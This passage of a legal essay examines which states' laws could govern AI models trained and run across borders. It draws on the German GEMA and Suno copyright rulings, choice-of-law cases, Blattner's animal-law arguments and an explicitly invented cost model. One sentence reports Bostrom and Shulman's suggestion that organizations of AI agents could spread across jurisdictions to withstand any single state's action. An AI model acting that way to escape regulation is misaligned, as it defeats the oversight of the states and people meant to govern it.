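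The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty never claimed that the weights stored its photographs, whereas GEMA argued mainly that the weights stored the lyrics and supported this with the model's outputs. An English judge given similar evidence about another model might well find an infringing copy. If the weights hold the lyrics, copying them to a data center in Frankfurt makes a new copy of the lyrics there, but if they hold only general patterns, all the copying took place abroad.

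OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice is also considering memorization in a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that the court's adviser thinks Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles.

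### A German order about training in America

The same Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, in LG München I (2026). GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Suno trained the model in the United States on millions of recordings, including six well-known songs it had extracted from YouTube by bypassing the site's copy protection.

Suno's model was stored on an outside provider's servers in Germany to shorten the wait for German users. GEMA argued that Suno had accepted this even if it hadn't picked the region, and the court held Suno responsible for the copies there. A developer can't assume that leaving routing to a cloud operator protects it.

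The court's order has four main parts, each tied to a territory.

| What Suno must stop doing with the songs | Where | What would take Suno outside this part |
|---|---|---|
| Copying them to train a model | United States | Training in a third country |
| Storing them in a model's weights | Germany | Keeping the model off German servers |
| Communicating them to the public by offering the model | Germany | No longer offering that model there |
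| Copying and publishing adaptations of them as outputs | Germany | Blocking such outputs |

Moving its servers would help Suno with only one of these. If it served German users from Ohio, it would no longer store the songs in Germany, but it would still offer the model there.

Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the Munich decision the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability. The court applied American law to the training, so that part of the ruling is narrower than this description suggests. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that an EU regulation requires courts to apply the copyright law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. The judges therefore applied the American doctrine of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and decided that all four of its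 factors counted against Suno, mainly because the outputs resembled the originals so closely.

GEMA could bring the American claim in Munich only because a German statute lets collecting societies combine their claims against one infringer in a single court. A photographer or record label has no such right.

Suno objected that this violated international law. The court replied that only enforcement is strictly territorial, and that the protective principle gave Germany enough of a connection to hear the case. That seems to stretch the principle too far, since states normally use it against threats such as forged banknotes, and composers' royalties are hardly comparable. The court's fallback reasons are more convincing: GEMA is based in Germany, most of the composers are German, and the acts in the two countries were closely connected.

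The judgment isn't final, and Germany would have trouble enforcing the training order against a company that kept its assets in the United States. The American government, by contrast, said earlier in 2026 that it believed developers could train on copyrighted works without infringing American law, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *German court’s AI ruling ‘remarkable’* (2026).

American courts don't always agree with their government, and a company that trains in Texas is still subject to copyright rules. In September, a federal appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters against an AI company that had copied protected material to build its training data, as Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reported. Anthropic settled another case, over pirated books, for more than $1.4 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000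 books.

### Could Germany forbid a way of training?

The copyright cases are useful if the German statute forbids a method of training rather than a way of treating running instances, because the California company trained its model in Texas.

Germany might ban a training method because its legislators believe it makes models suffer during training. If a model were trained this way in Texas and its suffering ended there, Germany would be in Getty's position. The weights in Frankfurt would be the product of a method that German law forbids, but they would not contain the suffering. If the method left a lasting tendency to suffer, every instance in Frankfurt would have that tendency, and Germany could claim that the harm continued on its territory, much as the lyrics were still present there.

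Proving this would be much harder than proving that a model has memorized a song. GEMA could put the output next to the original lyrics, but a regulator has no original to compare with a model's statement that it is suffering. The model may have learned to write such statements from human text.

German legislators could avoid the problem by borrowing from the British rule on imports and forbidding anyone to run a model in Germany if training it there would have broken German law. Smith's ruling would be no obstacle, because the statute would not use the word "copy". But unless they also required developers to keep training records, a German regulator could be unable to prove what had happened or where, as Getty was.

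### The argument about lax states

Some countries allow more copying for AI than others. Japan's copyright law permits most copying for data analysis, including by companies, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore has a similar exception. In theory, a developer could train a model in one of these countries and then use it everywhere. States with stricter laws would lose the training business without protecting their authors, and they might loosen those laws to get it back.

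The usual reply is that a seller must obey the law of each market where it sells. The Munich rulings support this for works that a model has memorized, wherever it was trained, but support it less well for works that leave only general patterns in the weights. The Suno order also covers training only in the United States. If Suno trained its next model in Japan, GEMA would have to show that the training had broken Japanese law, or wait until the model was available in Germany.

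The EU's AI Act tries to close this gap. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' opt-outs from data mining. The Act's preamble extends this duty to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop developers from gaining an advantage through lower standards abroad.

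It is unclear how much the Act achieves. A preamble can guide judges but can't create a duty by itself. The article requires a policy, but that does not by itself make every copy in Texas a breach of German copyright. Bristows adds that the Munich court treated the Act and copyright law as separate, so complying with one is no defense under the other.

An EU welfare statute could take the same approach and require developers to have a policy on how they treat models during training. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on a training method, because officials could demand the policy before the model went on sale. But a company could write a good policy and not follow it.

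### Threats to leave and actual moves

Developers have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI later told the Munich court that an order against copies in its models would force it to stop operating in Germany. It had an incentive to emphasize this, because it wanted GEMA to post security based on OpenAI's German revenue before enforcing the judgment.

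Some companies have kept products out of Europe. Citing unpredictable regulation, Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold from the EU its next models that could handle images as well as text. This is good evidence that rules can cause a region to lose access to a model, but it doesn't show that Meta moved any training, which it could continue in the United States as before.

Stability AI fits the theory better, because it was a London company that apparently trained its model abroad. But British copyright law may have had nothing to do with that choice. It reportedly trained the model on cloud servers, and a company that needs thousands of chips rents them where they are available. Suno is even weaker evidence, since it is an American company that trained in its own country.

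Chinese companies are the clearest case of developers using another country's data centers because of a legal limit. American export rules stopped them from buying Nvidia's best chips, so some rented the chips in data centers abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This gave them computing power they could not get at home, a far larger benefit than avoiding a modest welfare rule. Developers can thus move computing across borders when the reward is large, but there seems to be no comparable evidence of a developer moving its training to escape copyright law.

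### What leaving Germany would cost

Whether the California company would profit from sending its German requests to another country depends on the cost of compliance and what its customers will accept.

These figures are invented. Computing capacity costs $10,000 a year per instance, or $30 million for the 3,000 German instances. Complying with the statute adds 5 percent, or $500 per instance. Rerouting costs $300,000 a year for engineering and slower replies, however many instances move. The calculation ignores AWS's discount for global routing, because the company would presumably have moved these instances already if the discount were large.

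Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, may restrict where the company processes their data. Assume that 1,000 of the instances serve such customers and that each of those instances earns $4,000 a year in profit. The company loses that profit if it moves the instance somewhere the customer won't accept. The table gives the extra yearly cost of each choice, including lost profit.

| The company's choice | No customer insists on a place | 1,000 instances must stay in the EU | 1,000 instances must stay in Germany |
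|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 3,000 in Germany and comply | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Move all 3,000 to Ohio | $0.3 million | $4.3 million | $4.3 million |
| Move 2,000 to Ohio and 1,000 to Ireland | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $4.3 million |
| Move 2,000 to Ohio, keep 1,000 in Germany and comply | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |

If no customer requires the model to run in a particular place, the company saves $1.2 million a year by leaving Germany. It would stay only if compliance cost less than $100 per instance, which is 1 percent of the cost of running an instance. Even a cheap welfare rule could therefore lead the company to move all its instances out of the German data center.

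Customers who insist on EU processing do little to keep instances under German law, because processing in Ireland satisfies them too. The company can avoid the German statute completely for the same $300,000. If the EU passed the statute instead, it would protect the 1,000 instances in Ireland, a third of the original 3,000.

Germany has much more power over the company if some customers insist that their instances run there. The company's cheapest choice is then to keep those customers' 1,000 instances in Germany and move the rest. Germany could raise the cost of compliance to almost $4,000 per instance, eight times the assumed figure, before the company would rather lose these customers.

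The company would save nothing by rerouting if a market-access rule covered every instance serving German users. A ban on a training method might force it to spend tens of millions of dollars on a second model, however few instances used that model. It would probably leave the German market rather than spend that much to keep $4 million a year in profit.

### What holds developers in place

Rerouting a conversation is cheaper than rerouting cattle because a data center in Ohio that already has the model's weights needs only the text of the conversation and some free capacity. The company can also reverse the change the next day.

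Moving a training run is harder. The developer has to copy the training data and reserve thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Moving the company is harder still, because it involves people, contracts, taxes and investors. Developers are therefore less likely to move to avoid a state's law if it applies based on where the company trains or has its seat than if it applies based on where each instance runs.

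The supply of chips limits all of these choices. A state without suitable chips can't attract training however permissive its law is, and rerouting works only if another data center has spare capacity. New capacity also needs electricity, and a large training site can use as much as a city. Data centers may wait years for a connection to the grid. A developer that already has chips and power in Texas would lose a great deal by moving training abroad to escape a copyright claim.

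Staff location matters less for running a finished model, since engineers in California can manage servers in Frankfurt or Riyadh. It has more effect on where the company incorporates, because researchers may refuse to move. Even if the company did incorporate in a country with lax laws, American courts could still reach it as long as its managers and engineers worked in California.

The United States can also limit where other countries' developers train their models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses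 access to such data centers entirely.

The rule doesn't stop the California company from moving its instances from Frankfurt to Ohio. But a country with lax welfare law that wanted to attract Chinese developers would need an American license for the chips. The United States could in principle make good treatment of models abroad a condition of such licenses. Germany couldn't do this because it doesn't control the supply of these chips.

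## Choosing among states when several have a claim

In private disputes, such as those over a contract, an injury or a royalty, a court may apply another country's law. The Munich judges who ruled on Suno's training, for example, applied American copyright law to what the company had done in America. In criminal and regulatory matters, a court generally applies only its own country's law. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Courts have since refused to enforce foreign taxes and much other public law as well.

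There may be no single state whose law governs a model. A judge in a private suit has to choose one law for each disputed point to decide who wins. Each regulator asks only whether its own statute covers the case, and several may find that theirs does. If Congress bound American companies to a welfare rule wherever they operate, both American and German law would govern the 3,000 instances in Germany. It's also possible that no welfare law applies, as with the 2,000 instances in Saudi Arabia.

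### Turning a public duty into a private claim

An AI welfare statute would most naturally be public law, enforced by a regulator that fines developers. If a German regulator asked a California court to collect such a fine, the court would almost certainly refuse.

Courts abroad are more willing to enforce a right to damages than a penalty. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a New York law made a company director personally liable to creditors for signing a false statement about the company's capital. A creditor won in New York and tried to collect in Maryland, whose courts refused because they considered the law penal. The US Supreme Court disagreed, finding that the law compensated an injured person rather than punishing an offense against the public.

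A German statute could let a welfare group sue for money to improve the instances' treatment. An American judge might find such a claim hard to classify, because the money would benefit the supposed victims but the group would have suffered no injury.

The German statute could also affect private contracts. Under the EU's Rome I regulation, a court may take account of a mandatory rule in the country where a contract must be performed if that rule makes performance unlawful. Suppose an Irish cloud operator has promised to run the model in Frankfurt, then refuses because the company's instructions break German law. If the company sued in Dublin, the judge could excuse the operator even if Irish law governed the contract.

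### How judges pick a law

Suppose a welfare group sues in California over all 10,000 instances and the judge accepts its claim as private.

The traditional American method applies the law of the place of injury. In *Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll* (1892), railroad workers in Alabama failed to notice a faulty link between two freight cars. The link broke in Mississippi and injured a brakeman. He and the railroad were both from Alabama, whose law would have let him recover damages, but the court applied Mississippi law and he got nothing. Under this method, German law would govern the model's instances in Germany, Ohio law those in Ohio, and Saudi law those in Saudi Arabia, even though the company made its decisions in California.

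The legal scholar Brainerd Currie objected that Mississippi had no interest in whether an Alabama railroad paid an Alabama worker. His method, interest analysis, asks what each law is meant to achieve and whether applying it to the case would serve that purpose. If only one state's law would serve its purpose in the case, the conflict is false and that state's law applies. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a well-known example, a New York woman was hurt when her friends' car crashed on a weekend trip to Ontario, where the law barred passengers from suing their drivers. That law was meant to protect insurers from fraudulent claims. Ontario had no interest in protecting a New York driver's insurer, so New York's highest court applied New York law.

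Interest analysis is easy to apply to the instances in Germany, because German law doesn't interfere with the purpose of Ohio's declaration, which is to keep people in Ohio responsible for their machines. The 5,000 instances in Ohio are harder. In *Babcock*, each state's interest depended largely on where the people lived, but a model has no home. A judge could therefore decide that the purpose of a law protecting models for their own sake extends to every instance in the world, which would put that law in conflict with Ohio's policy.

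California's courts resolve such conflicts by asking which state's policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied. In *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976), the court used this test to hold that a Nevada casino could be liable under California law for serving drunk customers who then hit a motorcyclist in California. For the instances in Ohio, the test would probably favor Ohio law, because Ohio's policy would otherwise fail on its own territory. Saudi Arabia has no rule, so a judge might conclude that only Germany had a policy at stake and apply German law to the instances in Riyadh. The US Constitution would probably prevent this, because a court may not choose the law of a state that lacks a significant contact with the dispute.

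Many American states instead apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a test from the 1971 Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws. In injury cases, judges consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship is centered. They weigh these factors by importance instead of counting them. German law would probably still govern the 3,000 instances in Germany, because the test usually favors the place of injury in personal injury cases. But California would have a good claim to the other 7,000 if it passed a welfare law, since the company is headquartered and made its decisions there.

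### Comity and the vitamin cartel

Comity, which the Bank of Nova Scotia invoked without success, can also lead a court to limit the reach of its own state's law. Dodge (2016) cites an 1839 case in which the Supreme Court used comity to explain why courts recognize foreign laws, and a 2004 case in which comity limited the reach of American antitrust law.

The Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law, from 1987, asked courts to weigh many factors before applying American law abroad, including each state's interests and its links to the conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this balancing in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004), though the case is sometimes mistaken for an example of it. Vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and buyers from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine sued in the United States. Justice Breyer wrote that courts should read ambiguous statutes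 to avoid unreasonable interference with other nations' authority. But he considered case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable" and instead limited the antitrust statute to injuries in the United States.

Under this approach, an American AI welfare statute with no stated reach would cover only the instances in Ohio, as it would under the narrower reading of the statute's "focus". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) describes an objection by the legal scholar Ralf Michaels that also applies here. Breyer had asked why American law should displace Canadian, British or Japanese decisions about how to protect their own customers. Michaels objected that the buyers in the case came from countries without effective antitrust remedies, so they could not get a remedy elsewhere. Similarly, deferring to Germany would leave the instances there under a German welfare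 statute, but deferring to Saudi Arabia would leave the instances there unprotected.

### A stricter rule and a true conflict

American judges also use "true conflict" in a narrower sense than Currie's. In *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), London reinsurers accused of breaking American antitrust law argued that British law permitted their conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court found no true conflict, because British law did not require the conduct, so the reinsurers could obey both laws. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2023), the five-justice majority allowed courts to dismiss antitrust cases on grounds of comity only if foreign law required what American law forbade.

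Suppose the German statute requires a company to let a model end abusive conversations. Ohio and Saudi Arabia permit this, so the company can do it for all 10,000 instances, and there is no true conflict under the *Hartford* test. At the invented figure of $500 per instance used earlier, this would cost $5 million a year, compared with $1.5 million for the German instances alone.

This test is flawed because it gives no weight to a state's decision to permit something. Ohio may have chosen to leave companies free as deliberately as Germany chose to restrict them. Germany doesn't gain the authority to impose its stricter rule in Ohio just because the company can follow that rule everywhere.

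The laws of two states can truly conflict. Suppose Germany forbids a company to erase a conversation, so that the company could resume the instance later. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, similarly recommend storing enough information about the most advanced systems to reconstruct them. Suppose also that Saudi Arabia has a privacy law requiring companies to erase its residents' conversations after 30 days. If the company has answered a user in Jeddah from Frankfurt, it has to break one of these laws on day 31.

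None of the methods resolves this conflict. The place of injury doesn't help, because erasing the conversation would harm the instance in Germany and keeping it would harm the user in Saudi Arabia. Interest analysis doesn't help either, because both laws serve their purposes here. An American judge could decline the case out of comity, but the German and Saudi regulators would still apply their own laws.

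The company could avoid the problem in future by sending Saudi users only to the data center in Riyadh. Either state could also write an exception for conduct that another state's law requires, much as the cattle judgment lets an authority accept an equivalent plan. For conversations already in Frankfurt, the company would have to disobey one of the two regulators.

### Blattner's case for overlapping laws

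The legal scholar Charlotte Blattner thinks animals would be better off if more states claimed authority over the same conduct. In *Can Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Help Overcome Regulatory Gaps of Animal Law?*, Blattner (2017) starts with Cecil, a lion that the American hunter Walter Palmer paid $50,000 to kill in Zimbabwe in 2015. A ban on importing trophies takes effect only once the animal is dead, so she looks for ways the hunter's home state could regulate the hunt itself.

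She finds three ways in existing law for a state to apply its own standards to conduct abroad. A state may forbid its nationals and residents to do abroad what it forbids at home, even if the other country allows it. It may also claim authority over an act that finishes on its territory, and she argues that a trophy hunt finishes when the hunter brings the trophy home. In a contract dispute, a court may refuse to apply foreign law that gravely offends its own state's public policy, but only if that state also bans the conduct at home.

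Blattner would also let a state act against cruelty abroad that damages its reputation, and let any state prosecute the worst cruelty under the universality principle. A later version of the essay limits the reputational ground because states could easily abuse it. A majority of citizens would have to share the concern, the damage would have to be direct and foreseeable, and the state would have to be more affected than any other.

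Blattner's framework would help the United States more than Germany. The United States could bind the California company everywhere if it also banned the treatment at home. Germany could argue that the treatment of an instance in Ohio finishes when its reply reaches Munich, but the comparison with a trophy is weak. A hunter has to kill the lion to get its head, whereas the user could often get the same reply if the company treated the instance well. Germany would also fail the reputational test, since a California company's conduct presumably reflects more on the United States. And Blattner bases universal jurisdiction on the fact that most states recognize animals as sentient, but they don't recognize AI as sentient.

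She has also proposed giving animals a nationality, so that a state could protect them abroad as it protects its citizens. If Germany gave a model its nationality, every copy might be a German national, and Germany could claim authority over instances that had never run there.

The objection from sovereignty is that Zimbabwe should decide what happens to lions in Zimbabwe. Criddle adds that states typically apply their laws abroad only after their preferred policies have failed to win international support. Blattner replies that states already apply antitrust, securities and labor law abroad, and that limiting laws to a state's own territory leaves animals dependent on a single state for protection. Her first reply won't persuade Criddle, who objects to extraterritorial antitrust law too. Her second is stronger, but it assumes that the outside state is right about what the animals are owed.

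Blattner also argues that a state acting alone can lead to cooperation. In the 1990s the United States banned imports of tuna caught by methods that killed many dolphins. It lost the resulting trade disputes, but in 1999 it joined 13 other countries and the EU in an agreement to eliminate dolphin deaths. This is good evidence that pressure from a large market can produce a treaty. It is weaker evidence that a small country could do the same, since other states could ignore it.

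A related worry is that rich countries will impose their own culture on poorer ones. Blattner's book, *Protecting Animals Within and Across Borders* (2019), draws on postcolonial studies to keep animal law from contributing to the oppression of minorities. In a review of the book, van den Brandeler (2023) writes that Blattner asks states to listen to other perspectives, avoid racializing animal exploitation, and consult and collaborate in good faith. The reviewer doubts that this is enough, because overlapping laws seem legitimate to her only if all the states involved are committed to protecting animals. That would require the kind of international agreement Blattner considers unlikely. It also remains unclear when an animal's interests outweigh the risk of oppressing people.

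With AI, the objection would be less about custom, since language models are too new for any people to have a long tradition involving them. But it could still be about religion, as the Ohio sponsor's argument shows, and about the power of countries with large markets.

Blattner goes too far when she claims that applying law abroad is the only way for strict states to resist pressure from industry. In one of her examples, Germany refused in 2015 to ban the killing of male chicks because legislators feared that hatcheries would leave. Germany banned it anyway from 2022, without extending the ban to other countries.

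### A lead authority and mutual recognition

States could reduce the overlap by letting one regulator take the lead. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the EU country where a company has its main establishment leads on the company's cross-border data processing. Ireland's authority therefore leads on Meta, Google and Apple. Other countries' authorities can object to its draft decisions, and a board of all the authorities settles disputes.

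The system has produced large fines, but often slowly and only after other countries intervened. Ireland first proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million, but the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. Its draft decision on Meta's transfers of data to the United States contained no fine at all. The board ordered one, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, ten years after the first complaint about those transfers. In 2025 the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases.

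Naming a lead authority determines which state's regulator enforces the rules, so the states need common rules first. The EU could name one for an EU-wide AI welfare statute, but Germany, Ohio and Saudi Arabia have no common rule to enforce. Even within the EU, the California company could choose a lenient regulator by putting its European headquarters in that regulator's country.

Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own rules but accepts products that comply with another state's rules. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), Germany had barred a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained too little alcohol under German rules. The EU's Court of Justice held that member states should generally admit a product lawfully made and sold in another member state unless they have an important public reason to exclude it.

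Recognizing another state's rules works when states trust each other's standards. If Germany recognized Ohio's rules on AI, it would accept the treatment that its own statute forbids. The EU has tried conditional recognition for privacy, allowing transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it finds adequate. Its Court of Justice struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance. Agreeing that two countries protect AI models equally well would be even harder, because there is little agreement on what harms a model.

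### Treaties and universal jurisdiction

A treaty could set minimum standards and let each state enforce them on its own territory. States would need to agree on which systems to protect and from what, and to accept some form of inspection. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 did this for seafarers, and port inspectors help enforce it.

Campaigners have sought a UN declaration on animal welfare for more than 20 years without success, and it would not bind states even if adopted. Blattner explains the difficulty with an economic argument that Andrew Guzman first made about antitrust law. States that profit from production want weak rules, while states that mainly consume the products want strict ones, so they are unlikely to agree. The United States has leading AI developers and many of the chips, so it would bear much of the burden of a strict AI treaty. A state with neither would give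 up little by signing, but its signature would protect few instances.

Universal jurisdiction requires broad agreement that the conduct is an international crime, and a state that is willing to prosecute and able to get hold of the accused. In 2022 a court in Koblenz convicted a former Syrian intelligence officer, who had moved to Germany, of crimes against humanity committed in Syria. Belgium narrowed its broad law in 2003 after complaints against American and Israeli leaders led to diplomatic pressure. A German prosecutor who charged an American executive over the treatment of AI instances in Ohio could expect similar pressure, and there is no agreed international crime that covers such treatment.

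### What writers on digital minds propose

Writers on "digital minds", meaning AI systems that may matter morally for their own sake, have discussed cooperation between states only briefly. Bostrom and Shulman think it would be undesirable if the most ethically concerned companies or countries adopted rules so burdensome that they fell behind their competitors. They prefer that many states act together, though when they wrote they thought it was too early to call for government regulation. They also suggest that large organizations of AI agents with a shared goal could withstand the actions of any single state by spreading across several jurisdictions.

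Bostrom and Shulman worry about the kind of unilateral action that Blattner welcomes. The tuna case suggests that Blattner may be right about states with large markets. Bostrom and Shulman's warning seems to apply better to a country whose rule would simply drive developers away.

In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, the philosopher Bradford Saad distinguishes rules that prevent the creation of digital minds, rules that protect them from mistreatment, and rules that integrate them into society. He warns that preventive or protective rules in one place could push developers to create digital minds elsewhere, or to hide the features that would qualify a system for protection. The added coordination he calls for in *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* is within the field and with outside organizations. Neither Saad nor Bostrom and Shulman address whose law should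 apply to a model that runs in several countries.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) warn in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that conflicts of law could arise if states give different answers to questions about AI's legal status, such as whether people can marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

### One decision, several punishments

If several states had AI welfare statutes, each might punish the California company for the same decision. Many countries have a rule against trying someone twice for the same offense, but it generally applies only within one legal system. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), a man hired two others to kill his wife. They kidnapped her in Alabama, and her body was found in Georgia. He pleaded guilty in Georgia in return for a life sentence, and Alabama then tried him for the same killing and sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court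 allowed this because the two states were separate sovereigns.

The EU gives more protection, because a final judgment in one member state generally prevents criminal punishment for the same acts in another. In *Nordzucker* (2022), Germany and Austria had both taken action against the same sugar cartel. The Court of Justice held that Austria could still impose a fine if the German decision had not already dealt with the cartel's effects in Austria.

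If each instance of an AI model can suffer separately, it would make sense for each state to fine the company only for harm to instances on its own territory. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. On that view, Germany and the United States would be punishing different harms, even though both followed from one decision.

The German and American claims overlap if the United States also punishes American companies for what they do abroad. Suppose both countries set a fine of $1,000 per instance. Germany fines the company for the 3,000 instances on its territory, and the United States fines it for all 10,000, including those 3,000.

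| Rule on repeated punishment | German fine | American fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | $3 million | $10 million | $13 million |
| Each state punishes only for its own territory | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| The United States deducts the German fine | $3 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| The first judgment bars the second, and Germany acts first | $3 million | None | $3 million |
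| The first judgment bars the second, and the United States acts first | None | $10 million | $10 million |

Deducting the earlier fine seems fairest, because the company pays once for each instance. Punishing only by territory would leave out the 2,000 instances in Saudi Arabia. If the first judgment barred all others, the company would have a reason to confess quickly to the state with the lowest fines.

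Fines based on worldwide revenue are hard to divide among states. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. If three states' welfare laws set the same limit, together they could take up to 12 percent for one decision. They could avoid this by basing each fine on revenue from their own territory, but a state with many instances and few paying customers could then impose only a small fine.
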